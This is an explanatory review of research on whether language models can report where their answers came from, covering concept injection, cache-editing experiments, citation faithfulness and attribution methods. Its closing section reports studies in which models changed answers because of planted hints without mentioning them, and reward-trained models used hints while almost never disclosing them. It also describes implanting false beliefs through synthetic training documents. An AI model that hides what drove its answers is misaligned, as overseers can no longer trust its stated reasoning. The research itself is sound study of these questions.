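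The experiment developed an idea from Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained models on examples of risky or cautious choices. According to Plunkett and colleagues, these models could then say whether they tended to take risks, although neither their training nor the prompt had described them that way. Other models, trained to write insecure code, said that their code was insecure. Such reports are accurate, but the training may have taught the models to describe themselves as risk-takers while also teaching them to take risks. Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest that the models' original training text may have linked unsafe code with admissions of writing it.

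### Accurate reports that bypass the state

If that is what happened, it is an example of causal bypassing, in which an intervention changes a model's report without going through the state that the report is about. Similarly, a hotel might train its receptionists to be friendly and to tell guests how much they enjoy meeting people. The training may make a receptionist enjoy it, so that what she says is true, but she would say the same if her feelings hadn't changed. Because her report doesn't depend on her feelings, it does not meet even Comșa and Shanahan's lightweight standard.

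To detect bypassing, researchers have to change only the state and see whether the report changes to match. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, did this with states simple enough to overwrite. One was the activation of a single artificial neuron, a number the model computes when it processes a particular word. After ordinary training, models reported this number quite accurately for new texts. But when Tang and colleagues replaced it with a different number while the model was running, the reports often did not reflect the change. For neurons in the later layers, the reports were no better than chance unless the word came at the very end of the text. The models had apparently learned to estimate the number from other signals that usually go with it.

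Tang and colleagues then included altered values in the training. The models now reported altered values much better and natural ones at least as well, and they also became more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. They did not learn to report on neurons or layers left out of the training. The main results come from two very small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, and a neuron's activation is far simpler than a belief. But the experiment shows that training a model to give accurate reports does not ensure that it bases them on the internal states they describe.

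Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for signs of the right connection in a larger open model, Qwen3-32B. They trained it on the choices of fictional characters, as in the earlier experiment, and never on reports. Early in training, the model already chose well, but the weights it reported correlated at only about .25 with the weights it was using. Later in training, this correlation rose to .83, although the model's choices had improved only slightly. They then made 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, and measured which components contributed to choosing and which to reporting. On a scale where 1 means that the two patterns of contribution are the same, accurate reporters averaged .34 and inaccurate ones .08.

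Choosing and reporting seem to have shared more of their causes when the reports were accurate, as one would expect if the reports drew on the preferences. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose as well as larger ones but did not learn to report their preferences. The 14-billion-parameter version reported much better when training changed only its earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that a preference has to be stored early enough for the parts of the model that produce words to use it.

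### Detecting a planted thought

Other experiments plant a state in a model and ask whether it notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, introduced a method called concept injection, which he used on Anthropic's Claude models. Researchers first record a model's internal activations while it processes text about some concept, such as bread, and subtract its activations for neutral text. The difference is a list of numbers, *v*, that represents the concept. They then add it to the model's activations, *h*, during an unrelated conversation:

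new *h* = *h* + *αv*

The number *α* sets the strength of the injection. The researchers tell the model that they may have injected a thought, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about. The prompt does not mention bread, so someone reading it cannot tell whether the researchers injected anything, or what they injected.

Lindsey concludes that current models have at least a limited, functional form of introspective awareness, but he describes it as "highly unreliable" and says models still usually fail to show it. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, did best.

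Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two of the largest open models with 821 concepts. The success rates depended on the layer where they injected the concept, so the table gives the lowest and highest rates, counting only coherent answers.

| Model | Said it detected a thought | Named the right concept | False alarms without an injection |
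|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The models detected an injection much more often than they correctly identified the injected concept. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" 75 per cent of the time. Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple", and both models' wrong answers were generally common, concrete, pleasant things with no particular connection to the injected concept. Even a correct answer may not show that the model recognised anything, because injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to talk about bread. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, it named the right concept far less often.

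They conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't identify what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people may be aware that something has affected them and then make up a plausible story about it.

Even the detection is less impressive than the lack of false alarms suggests. Injections sometimes made Qwen agree with absurd claims. At one setting, it said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald found a real effect only at certain layers, where Qwen said yes more often when asked about itself than when asked any of these other questions. But the models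 may detect more than their answers show. When they denied noticing an injection, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" between 10 and 1,000 times more strongly than when there was no injection.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models can tell an injection into their activations from an ordinary influence. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, without any change to its activations. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even after the researchers had explained the difference. A model that reports an injection whenever its state is unusual will be right when there has been one, but it has not identified the cause. Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

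Singh and colleagues also argue that introspection in a strong sense requires a model to represent an internal state as its own, not just have access to it. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number was too high would detect injections reliably, but it would not represent the activations as its own. This requirement suits theories of an inner sense, like Armstrong's. Singh and colleagues accept that a model could more easily introspect in the way that Carruthers or Byrne describes. Accurate reports alone could not show that a model meets the stronger requirement, so they also want evidence about its internal workings.

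Two of the 2026 studies re-examine an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who had reported that models could predict and even control measurements of their own activations. The measurements turned out to reflect what the text was about. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers that saw only the input could match the models' predictions. A model could also control a measurement through what it wrote, for example by describing a kind act to raise a measurement of moral goodness. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, prevented this by making the model repeat one sentence 50 times. Each time, they gave it a score based on its activations and told it to maximize the score, without saying what the score measured. Four open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen3 8B and 32B, showed only small and inconsistent effects. However, controlling a state is harder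 than reporting it, just as a person can know that her heart is racing without being able to slow it down.

### What the tests leave out

These experiments are mostly about preferences, predicted behaviour and injected states, not beliefs that a model takes from a document. None of them used the most capable models of late 2026. Lindsey's best results came from the most capable models he tested, so the failures of smaller open models may not carry over to more capable ones.

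The closest case is an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues re-examined. The experiment gave models evidence that contradicted what they had learned in training, for example that the capital of France is Rome. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used the activations to measure the strength of the original belief and the new one, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group from examples. Llama 3 70B was right 46 per cent of the time about the original belief and 54 per cent of the time about the new one. But Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that saw only the two competing answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome", and it scored 49 and 57 per cent. With Gemma 3 27B, the classifier beat the model by a wider margin. The models may still have had access to the strength of their beliefs, but they could have scored as well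 without it.

Binder and colleagues also tested how well models predict whether a hint or a follow-up question such as "Are you sure?" will change their answer. Llama was right about itself 74.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5 per cent of the time. Llama therefore had no advantage over an observer in predicting whether outside information would change its answer.

When a model takes a museum's address from a retrieved page, it could have an advantage over an observer only about something not in the transcript, such as whether it would have given the same address without the page.

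## Whether a language model can tell if its answer came from a document

Suppose a model has a page about the museum in its context, answers "53rd Street", and adds that the address came from the page. Anyone reading the conversation would guess the same. The model may also have inferred this from the conversation, or it may have drawn on something the conversation doesn't show. To try to find out which, Afendulev and colleagues let models answer simple questions, altered the key-value cache, and then asked for a source report on whether the answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge.

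### Three ways to produce a source report

They considered three hypotheses:

1. The model reads the document again and checks whether it contains the answer.
2. The model compares the answer with what it learned in training. "Paris" fits what it knows about the capital of France, so it credits its own knowledge. "Tokyo" doesn't fit, so it credits the document.
3. While answering, the model leaves a trace in the cache that is related to the source of the answer, and it uses this trace when the user asks.

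Anyone with the transcript and some general knowledge could use the first two methods, but the third relies on something that isn't in the transcript.

The experiment started from 155 facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols and authors. Each dialogue began with a one-sentence document. The instructions told the model to follow a relevant document even if it contradicted the model's own knowledge, and otherwise to answer from that knowledge. When asked for the capital of France, the model was supposed to answer "Tokyo" if the document said "The capital of France is Tokyo", and "Paris" if the document said that the capital of Canada is Ottawa or that snow melted slowly on the hills. The model then had to say whether its source was "context", meaning the document, or "knowledge".

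The results without cache edits already show that the second hypothesis is not a complete explanation. When the model had read "The capital of France is Paris", it answered "Paris" and reported "context". When it had read about the snow instead, it gave the same answer but reported "knowledge". "Paris" fits the model's knowledge equally well in both cases, so something else must explain why the reports differ.

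### Editing the cache after the answer

If the model reads the document again to produce its report, changing the document before asking the source question should change the report. Afendulev and colleagues deleted the document's entries from the cache or replaced them with another document's, leaving the entries for the question and answer unchanged. All the documents for a given fact had the same number of tokens, so the replacement entries fit exactly.

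To test the third hypothesis, they did the reverse, keeping the document's cache entries and replacing those for the question and answer. Suppose one run reads about the snow and answers "Paris", while another reads that the capital of France is Paris and also answers "Paris". Copying the second run's question-and-answer cache into the first changes the results the model stored while processing those words, but leaves the text of the first conversation the same.

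| Document | Answer | Report without an edit | Edit after the answer | Report after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Tokyo | Tokyo | context | Delete the document | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo | Tokyo | context | Replace it with the sentence about Canada | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa | Paris | knowledge | Replace it with "The capital of France is Paris" | knowledge |
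| Snow melted slowly on the hills | Paris | knowledge | Copy in the question-and-answer cache from a run that read "The capital of France is Paris" | context |
| The capital of France is Paris | Paris | context | Copy in the question-and-answer cache from a run that read about the snow | knowledge |

The researchers tested two OLMo and two Qwen3 models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. They counted only eligible runs, in which the unedited model gave both the expected answer and the expected report. In every eligible run of all four models, the report stayed the same when the document changed but followed the transplanted cache, as the table shows. Copying a run's own cache back into it, or copying in the cache from a run with the same kind of document, changed nothing.

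The models could quote the new documents in every eligible run, so they had not overlooked them. Deleting a document was a less clean test, because when Qwen3-32B was asked to repeat the missing sentence, it reconstructed it from its own answer 26 per cent of the time. The results were nearly as uniform with Wikipedia paragraphs. After the researchers deleted or replaced a false paragraph, the models still reported "context" at least 98.4 per cent of the time, and 97.2 to 100 per cent of reports followed a transplant.

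Swapping the document did not affect these models, which relied on what they had computed earlier. In the choice-blindness experiments, most people did the opposite and based their explanation on the face in front of them.

But a report that depends on a trace will be wrong if the trace is wrong. When a trace is transplanted from another run into a model whose only document is about snow, the model reports that it took "Paris" from the document, which is true only of the other run. Shoemaker's imaginary quasi-memories could mislead a person in the same way.

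The trace seems to be mostly in the question's cache entries. In three of the models, copying only these entries between runs with identical answers changed 75 to 100 per cent of reports, while copying only the answer's entries changed at most 3 per cent. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the answer's entries sometimes mattered more. A model processes the question after the document, so much of the trace is apparently in place before the model starts to answer.

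The researchers also copied the question's entries from a snow run into runs in which the model had read "Tokyo" and answered "Tokyo". The false document and answer remained in the conversation, but the report changed to "knowledge" in all of Qwen3-8B's runs, 90 per cent of OLMo-3-7B's, 68 per cent of OLMo-3.1-32B's and 26 per cent of Qwen3-32B's. A model that checked "Tokyo" against its stored knowledge of France would be unlikely to report "knowledge".

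### Steering the report and the answer

In the two smaller models, Afendulev and colleagues looked for the part of the cache that carries the trace. They took the values (the part of each cache entry that supplies information to later words) in runs with a document that supported the answer, and subtracted the values in runs with an irrelevant document. The average difference, *d*, is a list of numbers for each layer. As in concept injection, they multiplied *d* by a strength, *α*, and added the result to the values in a new run or subtracted it from them.

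They calculated *d* from some kinds of fact, such as capitals and chemical symbols, and tested it on others, such as painters and composers. With *α* set to 3, the edit reversed between 98.9 and 100 per cent of source reports, depending on the model and the document. Random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1 per cent. In the main conditions, the models could still repeat their answers and quote the document after the edit, so it had not simply disrupted their answers in general.

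Setting *α* to 3 exaggerates the natural difference between the two kinds of run. At its natural size, the edit reversed fewer than half the reports in every condition and none in several. In a further test, the researchers avoided this problem by copying from one run to another, without amplification, only the component of the cache along *d* and a corresponding component of the keys. This changed 97.9 per cent of OLMo's reports and all of Qwen's, even though these components accounted for only 12 to 16 per cent of the difference between the runs' values and 25 to 36 per cent of the difference between their keys. Copying everything except these components changed 1.1 per cent of OLMo's reports and none of Qwen's.

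The researchers made all of these edits after the model had answered, so the edits could not affect the answer. In a final experiment, they applied the same *d* while the model read the question and answered it, with *α* set to 2. They always steered against the instructions. For example, they told the model to rely on the document about Tokyo and steered it towards answering "Paris".

| Instruction | Direction of steering | Model | Answers that switched source | With random changes |
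|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the document | Towards memory | OLMo-3-7B | 71% | 2% |
| Use the document | Towards memory | Qwen3-8B | 51% | 4% |
| Prefer your own knowledge | Towards the document | OLMo-3-7B | 85% | 24% |
| Prefer your own knowledge | Towards the document | Qwen3-8B | 73% | 3% |

The same numbers therefore affect both which source a model uses and its later report of that source. The experiments on causal bypassing lacked this kind of connection, since models had learned to give accurate reports that did not depend on the state they were reporting.

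### What the trace records

The trace may record only that a relevant document was available, and Afendulev and colleagues don't claim that it records which source the model used. Their main instructions required the model to use any relevant document it was given, so having a relevant document and using it went together.

Steering the answer does not separate them either, because if *d* carries the information that the document answers the question, adding it should lead the model both to answer from the document and to report afterwards that it did. The trace's position also fits this reading, since a model that has just read the question can already represent that the document is relevant but cannot yet have a record of how it answered.

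Distinguishing between having a document and using it requires runs in which a model has a relevant document but answers from memory. The researchers produced some by giving the model the document about Tokyo with two different instructions. When told to follow the document, the model answered "Tokyo" and reported "context". When warned that the document might be wrong, it answered "Paris" and reported "knowledge". OLMo-3-7B met these and some related requirements on 48 per cent of the facts, and Qwen3-8B on 78 per cent. In these cases, having a relevant document was evidently not enough to make the model report "context". But the instructions and the answers also differed between the two runs, and the model could have based its report on either.

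When the document says "Paris" and the model answers "Paris", it isn't clear what a correct report of the answer's source would be. The answer depends on the document in the sense that the model would have answered "Tokyo" if the document had said "Tokyo". But the model didn't need the document, because it would have answered "Paris" without one. Whether its report counts as correct might therefore depend on which comparison we choose. Farahani and Johansson used the first comparison to measure how much the retrieval model ATLAS copies. They replaced the true answer in the document with a false one and measured how far the probabilities shifted towards the false answer. ATLAS relied more on the document than on its stored knowledge when it had both.

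A choice between "context" and "knowledge" also doesn't separate the user's claims from a document's, since both are in the context. When several sources contribute to an answer, a one-word report can be only partly right. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) estimated how much a model's own knowledge, the user's claims and a document's claims each influenced whether it answered correctly. The model's own knowledge accounted for an average of 44 per cent of the influence across 54 combinations of model and test. The figure was 77 per cent for the GPT-4o family and 38 per cent for the Llama family.

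We also can't tell from the cache experiments how accurate source reports generally are, because the researchers discarded runs with unexpected reports. Still, 92 to 100 per cent of runs were eligible in every condition but one. With irrelevant facts, only 81 to 82 per cent of OLMo-3-7B's runs were eligible, mainly because the model sometimes refused to answer. So the models usually gave the expected report in these simple cases. But real search results are longer than one sentence and often only partly relevant, and the researchers tried only one wording of the source question.

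On the unedited runs, an observer could match every eligible report under the main instructions by saying "context" whenever the document answers the question and "knowledge" otherwise. The experiment therefore does not show that models have privileged access to their sources. It does show that they reach their reports differently from the observer, which meets Comșa and Shanahan's lightweight standard of introspection when the report is accurate. To meet the stricter standard of Song and colleagues, a model would have to report its source correctly where the transcript misleads an observer or leaves the source unclear.

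If the trace is only in the cache, it may not last. Software can discard the cache when a conversation pauses and rebuild it from the text when the user returns. If the software has also removed the retrieved page to save space, the model will process the question and its own answer as if there had never been a page. Judging by the transplant results, it would then probably report "knowledge".

### Telling its own words from the user's

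A model's answer becomes part of the conversation, alongside text from the user and documents. If the model later loses track of who said what, it may treat its own mistake as something the user told it. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested for this with a version of the reality-monitoring task that psychologists give to people.

Ranjan and colleagues tested six open models, four versions of Gemma 3 and two Llama models, using pairs of related words. In some trials the model got both words and had to copy the second. In others it got only the first and had to supply a second word of its own. It then classified the second word as external or internal and rated its confidence.

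In the first experiment, the source question came immediately after the word. All six models identified their own words perfectly, but this doesn't show on its own that they could tell the two sources apart, because a model that always answered "internal" would get the same score. With supplied words, accuracy ranged from 48 to 100 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B scored highest. The smallest Gemma scored lowest, answering "internal" for about half the supplied words when each part of the task came in a separate turn.

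Some of these errors occurred because the model had failed to copy the supplied word. When the whole task came in a single turn, the smallest Gemma failed to copy the word in 63 per cent of trials with supplied words. If a model reads "bed, dream" and writes "bed, pillow", it is arguably right to call "pillow" its own word, although the test counts this as an error. Allowing for such failures, most of the models identified supplied words almost perfectly.

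In the second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering questions about sources. Their accuracy fell, and they now did better with supplied words than with their own.

| Condition | Supplied words identified correctly | Own words identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76% | 38% |
| With feedback after each response | 57% | 57% |
| Both together | 66% | 48% |

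Ranjan and colleagues interpret the reversal in terms of Johnson's account of human memory, in which people remember things they perceived in more detail than things they thought up. A simpler explanation for much of it is that, without feedback, the models mostly answered "external" whatever the source. They called 76 per cent of the supplied words external, but also 62 per cent of their own. One version of Gemma got all its own words wrong in 376 of 400 sessions. On a standard measure of the ability to tell two things apart, where 0 means no ability, most models scored about 0 without feedback. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, scoring 2.0 after the shorter lists and 1.6 after the longer ones.

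Feedback brought the two averages together, but its effects differed greatly between models. After the shorter lists, Llama 3.3 70B improved to 2.3, although it now tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. The smallest Gemma fell to about −1, which means it systematically labeled its own words external and supplied words internal. To be wrong so consistently, it must have had some information about which words were which, but it reversed the labels. Feedback also made models more likely to miscopy the words they were given.

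People who take this test have to rely on memory. The models had an easier task in principle, because the record of who wrote which word was earlier in the same conversation. However, Ranjan and colleagues left the maximum context length at the software's default. If this was too short for the whole conversation, the earliest pairs would have been cut off, and some of the models' errors would have nothing to do with confusing sources. The test also used isolated words, not facts from retrieved documents. Larger models may do better, although size alone didn't help among these six, since Llama 4, the largest, did about as well as some of the smaller ones.

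### Measuring reliance on memory from the inside

A retrieved page often repeats what the model learned in training, as the document about Paris did. In those cases, the output alone doesn't show which source the model used. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) therefore look for a difference inside the model instead of asking it about its sources.

Their method runs the model twice on the same request, once with the passage in its context and once without. At each of a selection of layers, they subtract the internal state without the passage, *h*₀, from the state with it, *h*₁, and measure how far the difference points in a certain direction, *u*:

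shift = (*h*₁ − *h*₀) · *u*

For each layer, they choose *u* to be the direction in which these differences vary most across a set of example passages. A simple classifier then uses the shifts to predict whether a passage was in the model's training data.

The measure is therefore related to reliance on memory but doesn't detect it directly. As Yu and colleagues acknowledge, a model may take its answer from a passage even if it saw that passage in training. It may also answer from memory when the passage is new, because other documents taught it the same facts. A page about the museum written last week would count as unfamiliar, even though the model had already learned the address from older pages.

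The main test used WikiMIA, a collection of older Wikipedia passages, which were probably in the training data, and newer ones, which probably were not. Each score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen training passage above a randomly chosen new one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| What the classifier used | Average score across nine models |
|---|---|
| How probable the model found the passage | 0.57 |
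| The model's internal state after the passage, without a comparison | 0.76 |
| The size of the shift at each layer, ignoring its direction | 0.81 |
| The shift in the chosen direction | 0.84 |

The new measure did much better than probability-based methods, but only slightly better than the size of the shift, which did better on four of the nine models. In a separate comparison on three models, the new measure scored 0.91 on average, and an existing technique that translates internal states into predicted words scored 0.86.

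The collection itself is a bigger problem. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that the two halves of WikiMIA can be separated without using a language model. Using only the words in each passage, their classifier identified 94.7 per cent of the older passages while wrongly including 5 per cent of the newer ones. The best published method that used a language model had identified 43.2 per cent. Checking only the dates mentioned in a passage identified 52.3 per cent. A model's internal state reflects the words in its input, so it could differ between old and new passages even if the model had trained on neither.

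Yu and colleagues say their newer passages date from 2018 onwards, while Das and colleagues say theirs date from 2023, so the two groups may not have used exactly the same material. But the same difficulty affects BookMIA, a collection of book extracts and the second collection on which the new measure did well. The measure scored between 0.84 and 0.97 on BookMIA across three models, and the classifier that Das and colleagues trained on words alone scored 0.91. The word classifier still scored 0.80 when no author appeared in both its training and test material.

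When Yu and colleagues matched old and new passages by topic, the scores of three models changed by at most 0.06. This makes it unlikely that the measure only detects topics, but two articles about elections can still mention different years. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the scores fell to chance. This shows that the classifier was not finding patterns in noise, but it doesn't test whether the classifier relied on cues such as dates.

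On a third collection, MIMIR, the measure failed completely, with scores between 0.49 and 0.55. Yu and colleagues blame a flaw in MIMIR, saying that its training passages and its new passages come from different bodies of text. But *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), which introduced MIMIR, took the new passages from the test portion of the Pile, a large public collection of training text. According to *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025), random shuffling before the split keeps the two groups from differing much. If the groups had come from different bodies of text, they should also have been easier for a classifier to separate, as with WikiMIA.

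On those descriptions, MIMIR is the fairest of the three collections, and the measure's failure there suggests that it had been picking up differences between texts all along. One can still defend the measure. MIMIR's labels say which passages were in the training portion of the Pile, but Yu and colleagues tested it on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, whose developers may have trained them on both groups of passages. If they did, there was no difference in training to detect. Many of the new passages also overlap heavily with the training portion, so even a model trained only on that portion would have seen much of their text.

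The successes and the failure are therefore both hard to interpret. A better test would use models with known training data and passages that differ only in whether the model trained on them. *CheckMIABench* (2026) provides cleaner collections of such passages for two families of open models, and common methods for detecting training text perform worse on them. If the measure still worked there, that would be good evidence that training on a passage changes how a model later processes it. To show which source a particular answer came from, researchers would also need cases where they had forced the model to use one source or the other.

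### Facts learned from training documents

The user can ask where the model learned that the museum is on 53rd Street even if the context contains no document. Training adjusts the same weights for every document and doesn't normally store a record of which document each fact came from. A model that answers "from Wikipedia" may be guessing, as Sally may be when she says that she read about broccoli in the *Times*.

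*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) tried to build in such a record. Its method gives every training document an identifier and trains the model on the two together. It then trains the model to answer questions and cite the identifier of a document that supports each answer. The test uses documents that were in the original training data but not in these question-answering examples, so to cite them correctly, a model must have connected the fact with the identifier when it first learned the fact. This is like Otto noting in his notebook where he found each entry.

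A correct identifier shows that the document supports the answer, but not that the model learned the fact from it, since hundreds of other documents may contain the same fact. Training a second model without the document and testing whether it still gives the same answer would help settle this, but would be expensive to do for every answer. If only one document contains the fact, the document that supports the answer is also the one the model learned it from.

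Researchers can also create a belief whose origin they know, by writing documents that assert a made-up fact and training a model on them. *Believe It or Not* (2025) examines how deeply models believe facts implanted this way and whether they recognise that the documents are artificial. Before this training, a Llama model rated the documents on most topics as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as ones that began with an explicit warning. Training on them still changed its beliefs. Making the documents more realistic changed the original model's ratings little, and Claude 4 Sonnet rated the rewritten versions as more likely to be synthetic.

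Someone who recognises a hoax usually doesn't come to believe it by rereading it. Training, however, updates a model on a document regardless of how the model would assess it. The model could have described the documents as artificial-looking, but it still learned their claims.

After training, the models rated documents on the implanted topic as more realistic than the original model had. The researchers gave the models these documents to rate, so the ratings don't show whether a model could name the source of its belief without help. They do suggest that asking a model to assess its sources afterwards may be a weak check. If a document looks realistic to the model partly because it agrees with a belief that such documents produced, the model's rating isn't an independent assessment of the document.

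To test whether models can name a source unaided, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same made-up fact, one through newspaper reports and the other through textbook chapters. They could then ask each copy where it learned the fact, and ask a third copy, trained on neither set of documents, to guess the source from the fact alone. If the first two copies were no more accurate than the third, their answers would be evidence only of where people usually learn such facts.

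## Whether a model's explanations and citations name what it relied on

Users are more likely to look at a model's citations, or at the reasoning it writes before answering, than to ask it where an answer came from. Suppose a model says the museum is on 53rd Street and cites the museum's website. A reader can open the page and see whether it gives that address. If it does, the page supports the answer, but the model may not have relied on it. The model may have learned the address in training and then attached a page that agreed, and the citation would look the same.

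Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped cause the model to make it. In their example, a model that already knows the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" from memory and cites two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and the other that it has the best nightlife. The first citation is correct but unfaithful, and the second is neither correct nor faithful. Some systems produce unfaithful citations by design, because they write the answer before searching for documents to cite.

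Whether a model relied on the page it cites matters more when the information changes. If the museum moves and updates its website, a model that relies on the page will give the new address, while a model that answers from its weights will keep giving the old one, perhaps while citing the page that contradicts it. If the address hasn't changed, a visitor who only wants to find the museum may not care which source the model used. An unfaithful citation might even reassure her, since the page and the model's memory agree.

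### Removing passages to see what the model used

The obvious test of reliance is to remove the page and see whether the answer changes. This can fail when two pages both give the address, because removing either one makes no difference. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, therefore remove random combinations of passages. For each combination, they calculate how probable the model's original answer would have been with only the remaining passages in the context. They then look for a score *w* for each passage that makes this equation as accurate as possible:

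logit Pr(original answer) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + *w*₃*v*₃ + …

Here each *v* is 1 if its passage is still there and 0 if it isn't, and *b* shows how the model would do with no passages.

Suppose there are three passages. Passage A gives the museum's address, B is a restaurant review that mentions a museum near 53rd Street, and C lists the opening hours of the museum café. The model answered "53rd Street", and removing passages has these (invented) effects:

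| Passages left | Probability of "53rd Street" | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 98% | 4 |
| A and C | 95% | 3 |
| B and C | 50% | 0 |
| C | 27% | −1 |

Removing A lowers the logit by 4 whether or not B is there, and removing B lowers it by 1. If removing C never changes the logit, the scores are 4 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and *b* is −1.

Three passages have only eight combinations, so one could try them all, but a long document has too many. Cohen-Wang and colleagues treat each sentence as a passage, and they found that usually only a few sentences matter to a given statement. They therefore use the lasso, a fitting method that sets most scores to exactly zero and so needs fewer trials. In one of their examples, 32 random combinations were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

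Now suppose that B states the address as clearly as A, so that the logit is 4 with either passage or both, and −1 with neither. Removing one passage at a time would give both a score of zero. Random removal gives each a score of 2.5, because the logit averages 4 when A is present and 1.5 when it is absent, and the same is true of B. The equation now identifies both passages, although it adds their scores and so overestimates the logit when both are present, predicting 5.25 instead of 4.

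If the model learned the address so well in training that its logit is 4 even without any passages, every score will be zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider this the right result, because a statement that came from training should not be attributed to the context. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, object that a low score is then ambiguous, because the passage may be irrelevant or the model may have already learned the passage's information.

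A zero score shows that the model didn't need the passage, but the model may still have used it. As with the document that said "Paris", the model might have given the same answer without the passage and a different one if the passage had said "51st Street".

Trinh and colleagues trained three open models on cybersecurity texts and then asked them questions, supplying six passages with each. Three passages came from the training texts and three from texts not used in this training. The researchers adapted ContextCite and three similar methods and used their scores to try to distinguish the two groups. The best result was 52 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. Training also tended to change which passages scored highest.

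Trinh and colleagues conclude that these methods are unreliable when the context overlaps with what a model learned in training. However, their labels, like those of Yu and colleagues, record only which passages a model had trained on. We should also expect a passage's score to change after a model trains on it if the model can then answer without it. The result is still a good reason not to treat a low score as proof that the model answered from memory.

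Another approach is to examine the model's internal states. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) prompted models either to recall a name from memory or to read it from the context, then trained a simple classifier on these states. The classifier could reliably identify which source was dominant. An observer can therefore extract information about the source from the model's internal states, but the model does not necessarily use that information when it produces a citation.

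### Citing a page because the words match

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They gave it real questions, each with five retrieved passages. The statements it gave citations for were usually only two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". The researchers added one of these phrases to a different document, without any factual context, and ran the model again. If the model cited the altered document for that phrase, it had presumably matched the words without using the document's content.

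The model repeated its original statement in 63 to 70 per cent of cases. When it did, it cited the altered document at these rates:

| Document that received the extra phrase | Cited for that phrase |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| One the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues describe this as evidence that up to 57 per cent of citations are unfaithful. But the figure is the rate at which the model cited documents with planted phrases, so it does not measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. It also does not show that the model answered from its weights. The document it had originally cited was still in the context, so the model could have taken "Emperor penguin" from there and then cited another document that contained the same words. The experiment shows that this model often cites a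 document merely because it mentions the answer, at least when the document is on a related subject. Wallat and colleagues tested only one model, as they acknowledge, and it is now more than two years old.

Deep-research agents, which search for sources, read them and write a report with citations, have many more opportunities to go wrong. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) checked the citations of a small agent meant to run on a personal device. When the agent saw more of each source, the share of cited claims that the source supported rose from 45 to 58 per cent. Giving it the correct sources instead of those it had found didn't raise the share further, so bad searching was not why the other 42 per cent lacked support. Larger commercial agents may do better.

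This measure, which the study calls "faithfulness", is what Wallat and colleagues call correctness. It does not show whether the agent relied on the pages that supported its claims. The agent may also have relied on some of the pages that didn't support them, because a model can misread a page it cites. In that case, a check for support would show only that the page doesn't back up the claim, whereas ContextCite could identify the sentence the model misread.

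### Reasoning that leaves out a hint

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and reasoning models are trained to do this at length. Researchers test whether this text actually explains the answer by planting a hint in the question. They first ask a multiple-choice question without the hint, then ask it again with a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is a wrong option chosen at random. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

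*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the history of this test. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that cues such as an expert's supposed opinion could change a model's answers without appearing in its reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models in situations that rewarded them for using hints. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

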